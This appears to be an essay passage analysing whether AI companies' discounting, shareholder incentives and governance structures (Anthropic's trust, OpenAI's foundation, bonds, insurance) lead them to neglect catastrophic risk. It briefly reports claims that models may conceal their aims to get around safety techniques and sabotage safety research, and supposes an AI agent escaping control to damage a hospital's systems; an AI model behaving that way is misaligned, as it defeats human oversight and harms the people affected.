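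Employees at AI companies can also make money from their shares without waiting decades. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Two months later OpenAI dropped a rule that new employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. Early vesting helps a company recruit, but it also gives staff a stronger interest in the share price over the next few months. In other industries, chief executives cut investment in quarters when more of their shares vested. Vesting could plausibly have a similar effect on safety testing at AI companies.

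As a listed company, Anthropic also has to report every quarter. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates from prediction markets that news of the slowdown cut the company's expected value by about 4%. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue. Stein's model predicts this kind of reaction, because investors use one quarter's results to judge the quarters that follow. But the companies were already racing when they were private, so quarterly reporting can't be the main reason for their haste.

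### How Anthropic describes extinction to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 prospectus to these risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

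Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warns that if those models were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers didn't intend, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

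Anthropic acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk. Some had already said so publicly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at over 10%. The website The State of AI reports that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

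Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates this concern. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company to investors.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for presenting harms such as job losses and rogue AI systems only as possible costs to Anthropic. It omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business professor at Tufts University, compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam and compared it with the filing. Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that people may lose skills they stop using.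 Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders.

Anthropic could fairly answer that securities law requires a prospectus to inform investors, and that some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, come from other organisations' systems. But the criticism still identifies a clear omission, since a company can write 69,800 words about danger and follow the rules exactly without ever estimating the harm to people who don't own its shares.

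### What a delay is worth to shareholders

Some invented numbers show how far shareholders' interests would lead a company to protect everyone else. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. Releasing it now carries some risk of a catastrophe in which shareholders lose everything. Three more months of testing would reduce that risk but would cost the company $20 billion in lost sales and lost ground. Shareholders gain from the delay if

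d × $1 trillion > $20 billion

where d is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The delay has to cut that chance by more than 2 percentage points. If it cuts the chance from 10% to 9%, shareholders gain $10 billion and pay $20 billion.

The discount rate doesn't appear in the formula because the $1 trillion and the $20 billion are both present values. A higher rate would make the company worth less, but it would also shrink the cost of the delay if that cost is mostly lost future profits. Shareholders who plan to hold for a century would therefore reach the same answer as those who plan to sell next year at a fair price.

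The cost of a delay is hard to know. If Anthropic lost a quarter's revenue of $17 billion, the threshold at its $1.5 trillion valuation would be about 1.1 points. It would lose less revenue than that because it could keep selling its existing models, but it might also lose customers permanently. If rivals took 5% of all its future profits, the delay would cost $75 billion and the threshold would be 5 points.

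People who think the danger is large may conclude that even shareholders should want the delay. At a 10% risk, the bottom of Amodei's range, three months of testing would have to remove a fifth of the danger to be worth $20 billion, but at 25%, the top of the range, it would have to remove only about a twelfth. The case for delay then depends on whether three months of work can reduce the danger by that much.

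Delay would also harm the public, but a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify it for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If the new model would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a three-month delay would result in 1.5 million more deaths. That is about 0.02% of the eight billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points. Shareholders' threshold is a hundred times higher, although this comparison ignores everyone who might be born later.

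The 2-point threshold is wrong even for most shareholders, because they would die in the catastrophe too. The table shows the threshold for people who count their own life, which they value at $10 million, as well as their shares. The delay costs each of them 2% of their shares' value.

| Value of shares held | Cost of the delay | Smallest cut in extinction risk worth that cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | 0.002 points |
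| $1 million | $20,000 | 0.18 points |
| $10 million | $200,000 | 1 point |
| $10 billion | $200 million | 2 points |

A billionaire would probably value staying alive at more than $10 million, which would lower the last figure. Still, almost any shareholder with a modest holding should want the company to delay long before the share price alone would justify it. A board that tries to maximise the share price would therefore put its shareholders' lives at more risk than they should want. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board doesn't have to maximise the share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people the company materially affects and with "the long-term benefit of humanity".

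### When rivals may go ahead anyway

So far the calculation has treated the company as the only source of danger. Suppose instead that four companies, each worth $1 trillion, are about to release similar models. Each company's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and cost that company $20 billion.

| What happens | Gain to the company from lower risk | Cost to the company | Net result |
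|---|---|---|---|
| It delays alone | $10 billion | $20 billion | Loses $10 billion |
| All four delay | $40 billion | $20 billion | Gains $20 billion |
| It releases while the other three delay | $30 billion | Nothing | Gains $30 billion |

All four do better if everyone delays than if nobody does. But each does better by releasing early, whatever the others choose, because three-quarters of what the companies gain from its delay goes to its rivals. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it would remain even if every company had perfectly patient shareholders. A binding agreement would also make the delay cheaper, since customers couldn't switch to a competitor that had released early.

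A rival's release can also cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose one company's delay would reduce risk by 3 points, but a rival might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime and add all 3 points back. If the chance of that is more than one in three, the expected reduction falls below the 2 points needed to justify the delay. If the rival is less careful than the company that waits, the delay could even increase the danger.

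Amodei gives both commercial and political reasons of this kind. In the September essay, he writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any other slowdown measures to apply to the whole industry.

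*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposal on the day he published it. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to slowing down. The AI companies had a reason to agree, since in the example they all prefer a joint delay to a race. But a company that endorses a slowdown still gains by releasing once the others have slowed, so public agreement is weak evidence of what any of them will do.

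Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. If rivals copied a delay for the same reason, the delay would remove more than one company's share of the risk. In the four-company example, a delay that persuaded two others to follow would cost the first company $20 billion and bring it $30 billion. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

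### Whether the danger is too near for discounting to matter

Many recent forecasts put the harm from AI very close, although people who explain AI companies' behaviour by short-termism usually assume that it is distant. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it may "imminently" see what its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

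A 15% hurdle rate has little effect over such short periods. It removes 13% of the weight of a harm one year away and about a third of the weight of a harm three years away. A company would need a discount rate of about 115% to reduce a harm three years away to a tenth of its weight. No company in the surveys of hurdle rates has an average rate close to that.

When shareholders are willing to wait for profits, a catastrophe in the next few years counts for more. If a company's profits won't start for five years, a catastrophe in year three destroys its shares' entire value. Discounting then doesn't reduce the loss by a third, because the $1.5 trillion is already the discounted value of those later profits. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, so its shareholders wouldn't receive anything from the company in the meantime.

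Earnings targets and vesting dates could still lead a manager to cut this month's testing, but on average the effect is probably small. If earnings targets raised the perceived cost of a delay by 2.4%, as they do for research spending in Terry's model, the threshold in the race calculation would rise from 2 points to about 2.05.

Something else must therefore explain why a company would neglect a catastrophe three years away. The race calculation provides two reasons that don't involve time. Most of the victims don't own shares in the company, and a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Executives may also think the danger is smaller than their critics believe, or that their own company can control it. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If the company is wrong about the danger, a longer time horizon won't correct the mistake.

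This conclusion depends on the forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that there are many sceptics, and forecasters disagree strongly about how quickly AI will improve once it helps to build its successors. If AI can't threaten humanity for another thirty years, a 15% discount rate gives the harm only 1.5% of its full weight, and discounting becomes a serious problem again. A lower rate would therefore help a great deal if the sceptics are right about the date, but hardly at all if Christiano is.

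### AI harms that do lie decades away

Some harms from AI would take decades to develop even if the technology advances quickly. For example, people may lose skills they leave to AI systems. Chakravorti's register includes a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on an algorithm. A hospital can still turn to older doctors who trained without AI, but most of them will have retired in thirty years. If their successors never learned to work without it, the hospital may have nobody who can tell when the system makes a mistake.

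Political harms can last even longer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states. Such a government might take power soon and then be very hard to remove, because it could detect opposition early and would need fewer human soldiers and officials, so its victims would include people born long after the company sold the software.

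Discounting and omission both apply to these harms. At a 15% rate, $1 billion of harm spread evenly over the next fifty years, or $20 million a year, has a present value of about $133 million, of which only about $4 million comes from the last twenty-five years. But a company would rarely have to pay for any of this harm, because it would be very difficult to prove in court that one AI company had caused a country's doctors to lose their skills, or that a dictatorship would have fallen without its products.

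Even if extinction came in three years, most of the lives it prevented would have been in the far future, and a 15% discount rate gives those lives almost no weight. Discounting can therefore still explain why a company would ignore future generations. Forecasts that put the danger only a few years away make it a weaker explanation for why a company would risk the lives of people alive today, because harm that soon is discounted much less.

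### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage in building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

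Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By the race calculation, if a three-month delay costs $20 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $10 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, shareholders would gain if the six-week delay cut the chance of losing everything by about 0.7 percentage points.

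*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) puts the rise at about 11%. The rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay, because Amodei proposed federal AI legislation in the same essay, which may have mattered more to them. Anthropic had also disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was the same delay, investors could have known about it at least eleven days before the announcement.

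The earlier disclosure is better evidence that investors will tolerate some caution. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, and they still paid more than its proposed price range. But six weeks is short compared with the many years over which they expected profits, and a longer delay might have worried them more.

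The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Delaying those capabilities was not Anthropic's main aim, however. A model is safer if thieves can't steal it, or if its developers have had longer to improve its alignment, even if it arrives on almost the same date. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't include either benefit. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

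Amodei also promised that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by only about four months. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly less capable.

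Critics who fear extinction think these steps are far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to a driver's offer to slow down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the driver to stop. Amodei has argued that "even an extra year or two" before the most dangerous capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so no American company could provide the time by waiting on its own.

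## Ways of lengthening a company's horizon

Companies, investors and governments have tried many ways to get companies to give more weight to the distant future. Some change executives' pay or give more votes to long-term shareholders. Others commit the company to a purpose beyond profit, or make it pay early for harm it may do later. Requiring profit reports less often would probably change little, since companies could keep announcing quarterly results.

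### Longer-term pay

A company can make its executives' shares vest later, or stop executives from selling them for some years after vesting. Either change makes today's share price matter less to the executives. In the example based on Stein's model, a manager who gave today's price a weight of one-fifth borrowed $10 million from future profit and destroyed $5 million of value. At a weight of one-tenth, the manager would borrow about $4.4 million and destroy about $1 million.

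It is hard to tell whether patience makes companies successful, because successful companies also find it easier to be patient. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) addresses this problem using shareholder votes on 808 proposals at US companies between 1997 and 2012. The proposals were to give executives more long-term pay, such as shares they can't sell for some years. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.9%, so later differences between them are likely to come from whether the proposal passed.

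On the day of the vote, share prices rose by 1.14% more where a proposal just passed than where it just failed. Two to four years later, annual profit was higher by 0.9% of the company's assets. R&D spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, an increase of roughly a tenth of its average level. The companies also produced more patents, including more in fields new to them.

These results seem to conflict with Terry's estimate that some short-term pressure helps shareholders. Both could be right, since activist shareholders probably target companies where they see a problem. Flammer and Bansal warn against applying their results to companies without such shareholders. Only 65 of the votes were within five percentage points of the threshold. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, in *The Vote Is Cast*, found a similar jump of 1.3% after close votes on corporate governance in general, so part of the 1.14% may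 come from shareholders prevailing over managers on any issue. The rise in R&D is better evidence that the companies' horizons changed.

Flammer and Bansal also looked at ratings of how companies treat their stakeholders. After a proposal for longer-term pay passed, the ratings for employees and the environment clearly improved, but those for customers and society at large did not. This suggests that longer-term pay mainly helps stakeholders when the company expects to benefit too.

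Some boards tie executives' pay directly to social or environmental goals, which could make the company consider harms it would otherwise ignore. According to Flammer, Hong and Minor, 12% of S&P 500 companies were doing this by 2004 and 37% by 2013, and those that did became less short-termist and improved their social and environmental performance. But boards can measure this year's emissions much more easily than the chance of a leak in fifty years. Rewarding executives for avoiding a catastrophe is also difficult, because an executive who accepted a 1% risk of one every year would still collect the bonus in 99 years out of 100.

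### Extra votes and permanent owners

Another approach is to give more votes to long-term shareholders. Under a 2014 law, a shareholder in a listed French company gets two votes per share after holding registered shares for two years, unless shareholders reject this rule by a two-thirds vote. Loyal shareholders can then protect managers from traders who want quick profits. Marco Becht, Yuliya Kamisarenka and Anete Pajuste found in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* that the law had little effect overall, because most companies with one vote per share chose to keep that system.

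Extra votes also go to any shareholder who keeps their shares long enough, whatever they want from the company. In 2015 the French state temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20% to secure double votes. The state may well have cared about French jobs, but the law didn't require it to consider people living fifty years later.

In the United States, founders more often keep control through a class of shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.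 The extra votes may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand them. Three-year returns are also weak evidence of how a company will perform over decades.

In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no shareholders of its own and rarely sells its stake. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Founders who leave their company to a foundation may already have run it cautiously, so foundation ownership may not fully explain these differences.

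Permanent owners can still be impatient. After Novo Nordisk's shares fell steeply, the company replaced its chief executive in 2025. Later that year its chairman and six other directors left because the foundation that controls the company wanted faster change than they did. A foundation's charitable purpose may also affect how it spends its dividends but not how its company operates. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research, but that doesn't by itself change how the brewery treats rivers.

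### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. The board can therefore order a costly delay for the public's sake, but shareholders who dislike the decision can usually elect a different board.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Delaware law doesn't say how much weight directors of such a company should give each interest. Courts will accept almost any balance chosen by informed directors without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over it, so the people the company's public purpose is meant to benefit cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the lack of accountability as a reason for adding something stronger, since the legal form doesn't make directors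 "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of shares. The table draws on Lichtenberg and on Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
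| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain protected matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant in late October 2026. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they would lose no money from a delay. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion. The founders also have reasons beyond money to be careful, but by the earlier calculation for shareholders who also count their own lives, someone with $4 billion at stake would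 want a $20 billion delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by almost 2 percentage points, while someone with no shares would want it for any reduction in the risk.

However, the trustees can't order a delay themselves. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the AI standards expert Sharma (2026) explains that under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate.

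An important exception applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies' AI already creates. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report, which gives the trustees a veto. This may be what Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) refers to when it describes the trust as able to block major decisions. But the veto doesn't apply if the chief executive argues that the model is safe in itself.

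The trust's main power is to choose directors, who can replace the chief executive, but a vacancy can weaken that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors but had left one seat empty. The other six could split three to three, and the chief executive would then break the tie. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that its chief executive can order a pause, but nobody has tested whether the trust could force one if the chief executive refused.

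The trustees can also be overruled. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company published the trust agreement, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The worry that Amazon and Google might supply much of that majority has eased now that their shares mostly carry no votes. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups own shares that a long delay could make less valuable.

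The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days, but the trust's share does not expire. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms. This would stop investors from replacing all their elected directors at once. Mowshowitz still doubts that the trust would put safety first, because it looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

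Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that they must own at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. In a $1.5 trillion company, that stake would be worth less than $150 billion because non-voting shares and some others don't count, but few investors could meet the requirement. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but the public cannot.

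Anthropic publishes a yearly account of how it thinks it is doing. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with a commentary by the trustees. The report may embarrass the company if it falls short of these goals, but the company assesses its own progress.

### The OpenAI Foundation

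OpenAI relies on a charity with a financial stake. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

On paper, OpenAI has stronger rules for delaying a model's release than Anthropic does. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop a release. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, where Anthropic's directors still have to balance mission against shareholders' profits.

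The weakness of this arrangement is that largely the same people govern the foundation and the company. When OpenAI restructured, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The foundation also loses money when the company's value falls. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, its stake was worth about $130 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 2% would have left the foundation with about $2.6 billion less for its charitable work.

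The attorneys general of Delaware and California are better enforcers of OpenAI's purpose, however, because they oversee charities on the public's behalf and don't need to own shares. In May 2025, after talks with both of them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. An attorney general can defend a charity's purpose without waiting for a victim to complain, so that purpose can be enforced even when the people it protects haven't been born.

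### Budgeting for a pause

Authority to delay a model is of little use if the company can't afford a delay. Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, promises to customers, cash, profit forecasts and staff pay. The board should also decide in advance who can order a pause, who can override it and what happens to managers who ignore it.

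The 90-day safety delay is meant as a stress test, not a standard length. Anthropic's cash and credit would cover many times over the roughly $17 billion that its spending commitments require in that period. The effects on profit forecasts and pay would be harder to manage. If a sales team's bonuses depend on a launch date, the board can promise beforehand that a safety delay won't reduce them.

Planning ahead can also make a safety delay easier to justify to shareholders by lowering its cost. In the earlier example, a $20 billion delay at a $1 trillion company was worth it to shareholders only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. If contracts let the company resell unused computing power and customers had already accepted a possible delay, the cost might fall to $10 billion and the threshold to 1 point. Budgeting for a pause makes it cheaper to protect future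 people, though it doesn't give them any more weight in the company's decisions.

### Making companies pay early

Governments can overcome companies' high discount rates and short financial forecasts by charging for future harms in advance, for example through compulsory insurance. A company can ignore a distant bill, but it has to pay an insurance premium this year.

Mining law often requires a company to guarantee, before it starts digging, that it will restore the land afterwards. A 1977 US law requires this of coal companies, which usually buy a bond from an insurer. The insurer has to pay if the company doesn't do the work.

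Suppose a regulator required a $10 million bond for the company's waste pond, at a fee of 2% a year, but waived it if the company installed the lining. Installing it would then save the company $200,000 a year. At a 7% discount rate, fifty years of savings are worth about $2.8 million today, well above the $1 million cost of the lining. Even at a 15% hurdle rate they are worth $1.3 million. Counting only the first thirty years barely changes the result, because most of the value comes from the early years.

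Evidence from the oil industry suggests that bonds work. Texas tightened its bond requirements for oil and gas producers, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that small producers then did much less environmental damage. Much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

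Bonds fail when regulators set them too low or accept a promise in place of money. Several US states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up work because the companies looked financially strong, and some of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond also requires someone to estimate the damage beforehand, which is much easier for an open-cast mine than for a new AI model.

Compulsory insurance can cover harms that may never happen. Operators of US nuclear power plants must have about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, which brings the total available to around $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

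A similar pool for AI companies would weaken the incentive to race, because each company would pay part of the cost of a rival's accident. But the nuclear scheme limits what operators owe, so others would still bear most of the cost of a very large accident. Insurance solves the judgment-proof problem only up to the amount of cover, and insurers may not be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should address harms too large to insure by awarding extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did.

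Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, does $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers and is then shut down. Suppose also that such accidents are a thousand times as common as a $10 trillion catastrophe with the same cause, and that the same precautions prevent both. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company's expected payments cover the full expected harm from the catastrophe. The company would pay while it still existed, to victims who were still alive, and soon enough that discounting at a 15% hurdle rate would reduce the cost only slightly.

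The same calculation for extinction gives a much less practical answer. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people count as $80,000 trillion, so each small accident would carry $80 trillion of extra damages, more than any company could pay. Even the $10 billion award would be 200 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first and on someone finding out about them. A company that faced a $10 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide an accident, as DuPont hid what it knew about PFOA.

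### Whether patience helps future people

Making a company more patient may help only its future shareholders, since even an investor who holds shares for a century loses nothing when the company harms people who can never make it pay. This is a strong objection to long-term pay and loyalty votes, which can make managers count later profits and penalties but don't make them consider the interests of anyone besides shareholders. It also applies to foundation ownership, unless the foundation's purpose covers how the company behaves. The objection is much weaker against bonds and near-miss damages, because these make the company pay for harm to outsiders even if its managers care only about profit.

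A stated purpose can also answer the objection, because it lets a board count people who will never own shares or sue. Giving them even a small weight can change the decision. The same $20 billion delay would also cause 1.5 million deaths by postponing cures. The table shows the threshold for a board that adds the value of everyone's lives to the shareholders' money, with each life valued at different fractions of the usual $10 million.

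| Weight given to each life | Smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2 points |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.24 points |
| One thousandth | 0.04 points |
| Full weight | 0.02 points |

A board that valued a life at only $10,000 would therefore act almost like one that valued it fully. These figures count only people alive today. A purpose such as "the long-term benefit of humanity" most naturally includes later generations, and counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct would lower the thresholds further.

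Sceptics reply that companies abandon such purposes when they become expensive. In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted almost unanimously to write social and environmental goals into its constitution. Nine months later, after investors complained about its weak results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. OpenAI at first limited how much its investors could earn but dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring.

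The best-known case is the attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The case shows that legal control may not be enough, whatever the reason for using it, though it leaves open what would have happened if the board had clearly explained a danger.

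Anthropic's founders hold the votes that investors would need to change the company's direction, which protects it from what happened at Danone. The company is less protected from what happened at OpenAI, where investors also had no votes on the nonprofit's board. Their strongest allies were the staff. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock market listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's structure. If Anthropic's trustees tried to force a long delay, they would need the cooperation of employees who own shares and could leave for a rival that wasn't waiting.
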